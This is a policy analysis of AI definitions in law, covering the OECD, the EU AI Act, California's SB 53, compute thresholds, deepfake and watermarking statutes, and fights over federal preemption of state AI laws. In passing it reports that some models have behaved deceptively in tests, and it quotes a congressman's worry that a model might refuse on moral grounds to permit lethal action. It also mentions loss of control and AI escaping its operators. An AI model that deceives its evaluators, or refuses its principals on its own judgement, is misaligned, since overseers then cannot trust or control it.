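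The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on its definition of an "AI system" in 2019. The definition covers a "machine-based system" that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives that people set. Congress used nearly the same words in a 2020 law on civilian AI policy, and the 2026 order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" relies on them too. After ChatGPT's release, the OECD revised its definition to add "content" to the list of outputs, drop the requirement that people set the objectives, and cover any system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output.

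Two specialists writing in the handbook disagree about whether the word "infers" brings decades of older software under the law. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, points out that a traditional weather forecast, calculated from the equations of physics, fits the new wording although few people would call it AI. She thinks the definition leaves out programs that follow hand-written rules, such as ELIZA, because they don't infer anything. But Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the entry on Colorado's 2024 AI Act, thinks that nearly identical wording there does cover rule-based systems. No Colorado court had ruled on the question when they wrote.

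The third family of definitions comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that never passed. Its sponsors defined an "automated decision system" by its role in people's lives, as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" affecting consumers. The definition covers any technique, so a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants would count. B Cavello, who wrote about the bill's 2022 version, defends that result because an employer can use a spreadsheet to make a consequential decision. The definition misses software that harms people without deciding anything about them.

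Companies might also avoid such a law by describing their process as less automated than it is. California's privacy regulator tried to prevent this in the rules it completed in 2025, which cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A human reviewer keeps a company outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

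The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which didn't work for ChatGPT because it has no single purpose. Legislators therefore added a category, the "general-purpose AI model", for models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition leaves out specialised systems, however dangerous they are. Stan Adams notes that nobody has explained what "competently" means, and that the law often regulates people because they are incompetent, whereas this definition covers only competent models.

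These EU duties fall on the maker of the model, while the AI Act has other rules for the system built around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents along with the academic literature, and found the boundary between models and systems unclear. They propose that a model consists of its design and the numbers it learned in training, and that a system adds everything else, including the interface. The boundary can determine who is guilty of a crime. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material because it found that the parts they had added, not the underlying model, had drawn out the obscene replies.

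### Four products under four definitions

Applying the four definitions to everyday products shows how far apart they are. A court might disagree about some of the borderline answers below.

| Product | 2018 defence act | OECD, current text | Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 | EU general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes, it learns from data | Yes, it predicts which messages are junk | Probably, since it decides which messages people see | No, it does one task |
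| Credit-scoring model | Yes if it learns from data, and arguably even if it is a fixed formula | Yes, it predicts who will repay | Yes, this is the kind of system the sponsors had in mind | No, it does one task |
| Face-swap app | Yes, it uses a neural network | Yes, it generates content | No, it decides nothing about anyone | No, unless it contains a general image model |
| General chatbot | Yes | Yes | Only if someone uses it for a decision, such as ranking tenants | Yes, but only the model inside it |

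All four products count as AI under the defence act and the OECD text, so neither definition separates harmless products from risky ones. Drafters who use these definitions have to add narrower terms. Colorado's act defines AI much as the OECD does, but its main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Calculators and spell-checkers are exempt unless someone uses them for such decisions. The act therefore counts both a spam filter and a credit-scoring model as AI, but it imposes many duties for the credit-scoring model and almost none for the spam filter.

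The face-swap app falls outside both of the narrower definitions, those of the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the EU's general-purpose category. If a legislator copied either one into a law meant to stop schoolboys from making fake nude pictures of classmates, the law would not cover the software the boys use.

A chatbot's legal status under the EU's AI Act depends on what its user does with it. Adams and colleagues cite an example from the legal scholars Claire Boine and David Rolnick, in which a teacher uses an LLM to mark pupils' work. The Act lists education as a high-risk area and treats anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its provider. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then have to produce the risk assessments and technical documents expected of a software company.

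### How wording travels between bills

Legislative staff often reuse old definitions whole, change them slightly or combine them, according to the interviews behind the handbook. Consistency between laws has advantages, especially for companies that work in many places, but drafters can also carry over assumptions that made sense only in the original law. A 2022 law on the government's own use of AI took its definition from the 2018 defence act, and a White House memorandum did the same in 2025. Nathan Walker, another of the handbook's writers, considers both references mistaken because Congress had adopted the OECD-style definition between 2018 and 2022.

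The definition of "automated decision system" ended up furthest from its original purpose, which was to make companies answer for decisions made by software. In 2025, members of Congress used a similar definition in a proposal, later dropped, to stop states from regulating AI. A broad definition that lets a consumer protection law protect more people would also make a ban on state regulation block more of the laws that protect them.

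*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, checked 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions for text copied from three "model bills", templates that interest groups offer to legislators. The bills, 1,564 state and 240 federal, dated from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. The templates came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the American Legislative Exchange Council and, reportedly, the software company Workday. A bill counted as highly similar if it repeated at least ten sentences of a template almost word for word.

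Their chart shows 12 matches for the Lawyers' Committee, nine for Workday and four for the Council. That makes at most 25 bills, or about 1.4% of the total, so legislators seldom copy these templates wholesale. The test can't show how often they copy definitions, because a definition is usually a sentence or two long and the threshold was ten sentences. The handbook's account of widespread borrowing is based on its writers' reading and interviews, not on a count.

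Pham and colleagues also looked inside individual bills, drawing each defined term as a point and adding an arrow wherever one definition relies on another. If the arrows lead back to where they started, the definitions are circular. They found a circle in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a federal bill that closely follows the Lawyers' Committee template:

- "Personal data" excludes "de-identified data".
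- The definition of "de-identified data" relies on the word "process".
- "Process" means to perform operations on "personal data".

The drafters could break this circle by deleting the mention of personal data from the definition of "process". An older circle, in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, has done more damage. The Act defines a "consumer report" as information from a "consumer reporting agency", and a consumer reporting agency as a business that supplies consumer reports. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have used these definitions to argue that they are not such agencies and that parts of the law don't apply to them. Pham and colleagues describe these two cases but don't report how many of the 1,804 bills contain a circular definition, so the problem could be common or rare.

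The same drawings show which words a lobbyist would most like to change. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, another federal bill, defines 60 terms. Of those definitions, 36 mention "individual", which it defines as a person living in the United States, so a small change to that definition would alter more than half of the others.

### The same term in different states

The number of AI bills depends on what counts as an AI bill. In *The State of State AI*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) counted 210 state bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies build or use AI. Other trackers counted more than 1,000 that year because they included bills that only mention AI, set up a task force or update criminal law. A headline about "1,000 AI bills" therefore greatly overstates how many would place duties on companies.

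Gluck and colleagues expect uncertainty over definitions to remain one of the main problems for state lawmakers. The term "AI" itself causes the least trouble, since most states start from the OECD's definition and Texas copied it word for word. Definitions of generative AI differ in small ways that could matter. Two New York proposals cover only "self-supervised" models, which learn by predicting parts of their own training data instead of using human-written labels. California's law omits that condition, so it covers slightly more.

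States differ most over chatbots. Lawmakers in California, New York, Utah and Maine used five terms, from "bot" to "companion chatbot". Maine's law covers any software that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which would include even ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. New York's law on AI companions covers programs that remember earlier conversations and ask emotional questions without prompting. A shop's customer-service chatbot would count in Maine but probably not in New York.

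Some legislators use "AI" in the same narrow sense as many members of the public. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 bills and laws on labelling AI content. Six did not define AI. Others defined it as technology that uses predictive algorithms "to create new content", which specialists would call generative AI. That definition excludes spam filters and credit-scoring models.

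Other countries have similar gaps. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU. Three-quarters of the binding laws and rules they found relevant to general-purpose AI don't define it. Definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where mistakes matter least because the documents aren't binding.

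### Thresholds based on computing power

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most advanced models often set a threshold for the number of simple arithmetic steps, called operations, used to train a model. Researchers found early on that models trained with more operations tended to be more capable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

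| Law or rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 operations | A model that also generates language, or makes images or video from text, probably counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer has extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
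| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | The model is a "frontier model" |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would count as a systemic risk under EU law but would not be a frontier model under California or New York law. New York's law has since moved closer to California's. The version of the RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in California's SB 53.

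Unlike earlier thresholds, California's SB 53 includes computing done after the main training run. Developers now do much of their work at that stage, for example by rewarding a model for solving problems correctly. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model in California. A law that counted only the main run would not cover it. SB 53 might not count the computing a model uses to answer questions, even though newer models improve their answers by working through a problem for longer.

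Critics argue that the number of operations is a poor guide to danger. Anna Lenhart, who wrote the handbook's entry on the EU AI Act, cites computer scientists who point out that better data, training methods and model design can make a model more capable without more computing. Other scholars she cites say that general-purpose models of any size can cause misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. Miranda Bogen, who wrote the entry on SB 53, adds that the law may miss small models trained to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation, and groups of small models that are more capable when used together.

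A threshold may also encourage developers to keep their models just below it instead of making them safer. Some would end up there without trying to avoid the law, because getting the same ability from less computing saves money. SB 53 places most of its duties on developers, so a large company that has trained even one model above the threshold still has to publish its safety framework. But it could release a more capable model that falls below the threshold without the report that the law requires for each new frontier model.

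Better algorithms make any fixed threshold on training computation less strict. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers need a third as much computing to reach the same ability. If a model took 10^26 operations in the first year, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in the second and 1.1 × 10^25 in the third. The most powerful models could then fall below a limit meant to cover them. American export controls had the opposite problem in the 1990s, when ordinary computers kept exceeding a limit meant for the most powerful machines.

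Lawmakers still have good reason to keep a threshold. A developer knows how many operations it used as soon as training ends, while testers may need months to discover what a model can do, and some models have behaved deceptively in tests. A high threshold also spares small companies, because reaching it is expensive. Officials can use the threshold as a simple first filter, as long as nobody assumes that a model below it is safe.

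Regulators would need the developers' own records, because outsiders can't count the operations. Schwab and colleagues had to rely on published outside estimates to decide that neither France, home of Mistral, nor Canada, home of Cohere, had a developer above SB 53's line in July 2026. An error in those estimates could put a company on the wrong side of the line.

The alternatives have weaknesses of their own:

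- **The size of the company.** SB 53 already uses revenue for its heaviest duties, and an EU law on online platforms counts monthly users, with a threshold of 45 million. This is simple to check, but it misses a small company that builds a dangerous model.
- **What the model can do.** President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, covered large models that could pose serious risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. This comes closest to the real concern, but it requires reliable tests.
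- **A number that officials can override.** Under the EU's guidelines, a model above 10^23 operations that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, and one below the line can be if it is versatile enough. Companies lose some certainty as a result.

A legislature could also count all the computing a company uses, including for research. That total might identify the leading developers even when their individual models fall below the threshold. California requires its Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year. Only the legislature can change them, however, which may take too long if training methods improve quickly.

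### Deepfakes in statute

Of the 1,804 bills that Pham and colleagues collected, 542 dealt with synthetic content and generative AI, more than any other subject. Some drafters define a deepfake by the technique used to make it, and others by the harm it causes.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 focuses more on harm than on the technology used. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act's full name includes the word "deepfakes", but its legal term for a fake image is "digital forgery". The definition covers images made with AI or any other technological means, so it includes fakes made with ordinary editing software as well as those made with a face-swap app. However, a reasonable person must find the image "indistinguishable" from a real one,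 so a crude fake might fall outside the law even though it could still humiliate the victim.

State election laws also differ on whether to target deception or the use of AI. A 2019 Texas law defined a "deep fake video" as one made to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it could cover a video edited by hand to reverse a candidate's meaning, as happened to Rahul Gandhi in India. Wisconsin's 2024 law requires a disclosure on political advertisements whose sound or video comes substantially from generative AI, whether or not anyone is likely to be deceived. Under that law, the hand-edited video would need no label, but a campaign video with a harmless AI-generated street scene would, even though Texas wouldn't count it as a deepfake.

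A failed Connecticut bill quoted by Fábrega and colleagues was meant to combine the two approaches. It covered media, made with AI "or other means", that a reasonable person would believe showed someone's real words or conduct. This wording includes both AI fakes and cheapfakes of real people but excludes obvious parody.

### What "watermarking" means in a bill

Many bills would require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, often by "watermarking" it. Specialists use the word for a pattern inside the content itself, which may be visible, like a logo in the corner of a picture, or invisible and detectable only by software. Fábrega and colleagues found that policy documents sometimes use "watermarking" for invisible patterns alone, sometimes for several methods together, and sometimes for every way of tracing where content came from. The broadest use includes metadata, which is information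 attached to a file, such as the date and the program that made it.

A user can crop out a visible logo, and a screenshot doesn't copy an image's metadata. If a law requires a "watermark" without specifying the kind, a company could comply with a mark that disappears the first time someone shares the image. Biden's 2023 executive order described watermarks as "typically difficult to remove", which is true of only some methods.

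Text is especially hard to mark. OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's writing but decided not to use it. It worried that people could easily remove the watermark, that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT for help with the language, and that even a low rate of false alarms would be too high. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, a school district checking 10,000 honest essays would accuse 100 innocent pupils. Commercial interests may have mattered too, since 30% of users in a survey said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its text.

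A hidden mark doesn't help people who can't detect it. By September 2025 Google and Meta had put invisible watermarks on AI content but, unlike Amazon, had not released a public detector, so a voter who saw a suspicious video could not check it for either company's mark. California's law on AI content, SB 942, is clearer than most because it distinguishes "manifest" disclosures, which people can easily see, from "latent" ones, which they can't. Legislators who use those two terms at least have to decide whether a mark is for viewers or investigators.

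### When to leave AI out of the law

Nicholas Garcia, one of the editors of Adams and colleagues' handbook, ends it by advising lawmakers to consider not defining AI at all. He suggests they ask whether a law's aim depends on whether a system is AI. Discrimination, fraud, unsafe products and invasions of privacy are all older than AI. If a bank unfairly refuses loans to one ethnic group, the harm is the same whether the decision came from a manager, a formula or a neural network. Garcia also takes the difficulty of defining AI as evidence that a law can sometimes do without the definition. Drafters keep adding terms such as "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" because those terms largely determine what the law covers.

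A definition tied to one technology can also become outdated. Lawmakers wrote early American telecommunications law for voice calls over dedicated circuits, so officials later struggled to classify networks that send data in packets, as the internet does. Rules written for the chatbots of 2026 may likewise be hard to apply to later AI systems.

Some laws have to specify the technology they cover, not only the harm they address. A rejected borrower may never learn that software scored her application unless the lender has to tell her, and a rule requiring that notice has to identify the software. Laws that require companies to test the most advanced models before release apply before those models have harmed anyone, so legislators can't define them by harm and have to use computing power, ability or company size.

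## What happens when lawmakers treat present harms and catastrophic risk together?

Legislators can write a law about one harm or one kind of system, but they often start by discussing "AI" as a whole. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news article on the congressman's website, describes a different worry from each member. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images from someone's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let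 US forces take lethal action. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

These worries need different remedies. Agencies can set rules for their own staff, and the Pentagon can write its requirements into contracts. Fake pornography is a matter for criminal law, and Congress had already dealt with part of Timmons's question 11 months earlier, when it made it a crime to publish such images, though not to make them and keep them private. None of these measures would address Crane's question about how companies build the most powerful models.

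The article quotes only a remark or two from each member, which is too little to show that anyone confused one danger with another. Roundtable members can also raise whatever they like, because they have no text to vote on. Bills are better evidence of what happens when lawmakers combine the issues, because a bill has to state what it covers.

### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies from following 50 sets of rules. The ban covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but allowed laws that make AI easier to develop or use.

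With a definition that broad, the ban would have reached laws unrelated to building advanced AI. States couldn't have enforced rules requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or political advertisers to label deepfakes. The House exempted laws that carry criminal penalties, so bans on AI-made images of child abuse would mostly have survived. Laws that let victims sue or required companies to prevent harm were exempt only if they applied to AI and other technology alike.

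Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that month, citing state laws against AI-made sexual images and deceptive election deepfakes. The main objector in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where state law protects singers from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading Senate supporter. Under it, the ban would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and personal likeness if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics replied that companies would call any effective child-safety law a disproportionate burden. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise and proposed deleting the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

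The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea. Cruz himself voted to delete the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Other senators disliked overriding the states on any subject, or objected to the threat to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI. The vote therefore doesn't show how many senators were thinking about deepfakes or children.

The defeat of the proposed ban on state AI laws is still the best evidence for treating present harms and catastrophic risk together. People who wanted to protect children, musicians and voters defeated the ban, which would also have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk. Advocates of those laws benefited without having to persuade most senators that AI could cause a catastrophe. Less than three months later, California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk that the ban would have made unenforceable.

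### A narrower ban and a smaller coalition

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, later removed most present harms from their proposals.

| Proposal | State laws it would have overridden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI or automated decisions, for ten years | The Senate voted 99–1 to delete it |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | The same laws for five years, with conditional exceptions for child safety and likeness | Blackburn withdrew her support |
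| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | The sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks that the act itself covers | Pending in committee |

Before the two 2026 proposals, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but dropped the effort in December 2025. A press release quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers among the opponents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which issued the release, also campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but its president spoke of "safeguards that protect kids, workers, and families".

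On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI. Those exceptions would have answered some of the objections to the 2025 ban. But they applied only to the draft law, so the order did not stop the Justice Department from suing a state over a child-safety law.

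The administration's case for preemption also relied on a broad use of "AI". In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying the states were "going in fifty different directions" and citing 1,200 bills. Hayden notes that states enacted 136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which only 26 directly regulated AI companies. He examined 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, from 12 states, set rules for developers or users of AI. The rest included budget items for university courses and AI wildfire forecasting. The institute wants strong protections for children online, but Hayden doesn't oppose preemption as such, and readers can check his count against the laws.

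In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen only state laws on the development of AI models and left states free to regulate how people use them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the line between development and use is hard to draw. A state could still require a chatbot to tell users that it isn't human, but a rule that forced the company to retrain the chatbot might count as regulating development.

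Opposition came from several directions. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported objections from the left in Trahan's own state. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

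The sponsors spent seven weeks rewriting the June draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The new bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, supported the new bill.

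Trahan's office presents this as a success, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Still, the rewrite gave groups that mainly care about present harms less reason to oppose preemption. People worried about catastrophe have a harder choice, because they would gain national rules but lose state laws like SB 53.

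The FRONTIER Act is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the next Congress to want stricter AI rules but notes that a president who prefers light regulation could veto them. He sees this as an opportunity for a modest law. Trump has opposed state regulation more consistently than he has supported any particular federal rule, so a stalemate seems at least as likely.

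### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 covered only catastrophic risk. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, said it mostly required safety testing that the leading companies had already promised to do. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation or make companies reluctant to share their models.

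Other opponents objected that the bill neglected present harms. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it focused on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as discrimination, misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security".

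A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe it addressed | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Duty before release | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
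| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Penalties | The state could sue developers over harm or an imminent threat | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow the developer's own framework |
| Bias, fraud and fake images | Not covered | Not covered |

If the neglect of present harms had been decisive for Newsom, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too, because it also covers only the largest models and catastrophic risk. The two bills differed in what they required of companies. After the controversy over SB 1047, state legislators turned from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Experts Newsom had appointed also recommended transparency, and Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53. The objection about present harms may have given opponents a respectable public argument without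 changing the result.

Newsom may also have been more willing to sign a bill on catastrophic risk because legislators were addressing present harms in separate bills that session. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he signed SB 243, which lets people sue companion chatbot makers that fail to take required precautions.

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* lists bills in other states that combine the two issues. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah would also require companies that build frontier models to publish plans for protecting children, while a Massachusetts bill copies California's text without adding this requirement. These bills allow a better comparison than SB 1047 and SB 53 because legislators introduced them in the same year with similar rules on catastrophe. If bills with the child protection requirement attracted more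 sponsors or advanced further than bills without it, that would support joining the issues, though researchers would have to allow for differences between the states.

### Europe's late addition

The European Commission had designed the EU's AI Act around uses such as hiring and lending, so the EU "scrambled to modify" it after ChatGPT appeared, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for makers of large general models. That November, with the talks nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

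The dispute threatened to bring down the whole Act, including the rules on hiring and lending that member states had spent more than two years negotiating. It is an example of how objections to rules on one kind of danger can endanger rules on another. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 only after three days of talks. The Act's long history may have helped it survive, since governments that had already put so much work into the law had reason to compromise. A separate law on general-purpose models might also have taken years to pass.

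Combining the issues also produced a vague duty. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A company can't tell from that definition whether to test its model for racial bias, for help with biological weapons or for both. A code of practice published in July 2025 named four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of the four, and civil rights groups had complained during the drafting that it was becoming a secondary concern.

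The two parts of the Act have also moved at different speeds. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which cover hiring and lending. Putting both kinds of danger in one law doesn't mean officials will give them equal attention.

### A law about one harm

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, took only 11 months to become law. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in June 2024, after teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for a law. The Senate passed it that December, but the House didn't vote before the session ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it without opposition in February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed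 it on 19 May.

Three days after the signing, the House voted for the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which shows that voting for a law on one harm doesn't commit legislators to protecting people from others. Cruz led the Senate effort for both measures.

The Act had advantages besides its narrow subject. The victims it sought to protect were sympathetic, and the first lady campaigned for it. Its duties fell on people who publish such images and on online platforms, not on companies that build AI. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the 48-hour deadline, but the AI industry had little reason to fight the Act.

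Similar bills have moved more slowly, so a narrow subject evidently isn't enough to get a bill through Congress. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of fake sexual images sue the people who make or share them. It passed the Senate in January 2026 but had not passed the House as of August, according to a list of federal bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026). The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which also concerns a single kind of deepfake, had only been introduced.

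### Is it better to join the issues or separate them?

Combining the two issues probably helps more with blocking a bill than with passing one. Opponents of a bill need to agree only that it should fail. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about biological weapons can both oppose a ban on state AI laws without agreeing on what the states should do. To pass a bill, they would have to agree on who must do what, and each subject added to the bill brings new opponents.

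The moratorium and the TAKE IT DOWN Act fit this explanation. The EU's AI Act doesn't fit as well, because it combined both kinds of danger and passed, and SB 1047 failed even though it addressed only one. Four cases are too few to show which pattern is typical, especially since each became prominent partly because of how it ended. They also come from three different legislatures, and each outcome has another possible explanation, such as states' rights for the moratorium and the cost to companies for SB 1047.

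State legislatures could provide a larger sample. Gluck and colleagues found that in 2025 state lawmakers turned from broad AI laws to narrower ones. A Connecticut bill began as broad rules for high-risk systems, but the state senate passed a much smaller version that mostly required transparency, and it didn't become law. Levy's Associated Press report, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), describes the same change that year. Lawmakers whose wide-ranging bills had failed returned with more targeted ones on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and preventing a catastrophe.

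This trend is only indirect evidence for separating the issues. The broad state bills mostly combined several present harms, such as bias in hiring, insurance and housing, and seldom included catastrophic risk. They may have failed because they would have placed duties on thousands of businesses, whereas a law on frontier models affects only a few large companies.

The argument that combined discussion leads to bad laws also assumes that legislators don't know the difference between the two kinds of danger. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. The research on which definitions of AI policymakers prefer didn't test what they know. In a 2023 study, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy and found that stories drew about as much interest as expert information. That suggests that a vivid case can get a legislator's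 attention, but it doesn't show what the legislator understood.

A better test would give legislators or their staff short descriptions of AI incidents and ask which existing law, if any, covers each one. Half the participants could first read a single briefing on fraud, fake images and loss of control, and the other half could read a separate briefing on each. If the combined briefing led to more wrong answers, critics would have evidence that combining the topics confuses lawmakers. Members of Congress would be hard to study this way because they seldom answer surveys, but their staff write much of the legislation and may be easier to recruit.

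## Does blurred language cost safety advocates their credibility?

People who warn about AI need lawmakers and voters to believe them, and loose language may make that harder. "AI safety" can refer to several goals, so listeners may not know what an advocate wants. Parents who join a campaign to protect children may feel tricked when they learn that its founders mainly fear human extinction. People who think a warning about future systems is about today's chatbots may decide it was false. Researchers have measured which warnings appeal to people, but have done little to measure whether people stop trusting the advocates who give them.

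### Three meanings of "AI safety"

| Meaning | The danger | Who tends to use it this way | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Advanced AI causes mass deaths or escapes human control | The Center for AI Safety, authors of frontier-model bills | Independent audits of the most powerful models |
| Protecting users, especially children | A chatbot encourages self-harm or sends a child sexual messages | Parents' groups, state attorneys general | Age checks, rules on how to respond to a user in crisis |
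| Securing systems | Attackers steal or corrupt a model, or use one to break into other systems | Security agencies, company security teams | Guarding model files, testing for software flaws |

A companion chatbot that runs on a small model may be safe in the sense that it is no help to a terrorist, but still harm a depressed teenager. If its maker announces that it has "passed safety testing", parents can't tell whether anyone tested how it answers a child who mentions suicide.

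Britain and the United States have both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Each country announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit to test the most advanced models. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Three days later the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

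Much of the work continued under the new names. Both bodies kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and the British one kept studying loss of control. Ministers evidently found "security" easier to defend than "safety", which some politicians had come to associate with censorship. But "security" can mislead too. Engineers usually call it a security failure when an attacker breaks into a system and a safety failure when the system does harm without being attacked, so a model that escaped its operators' control would be a safety failure.

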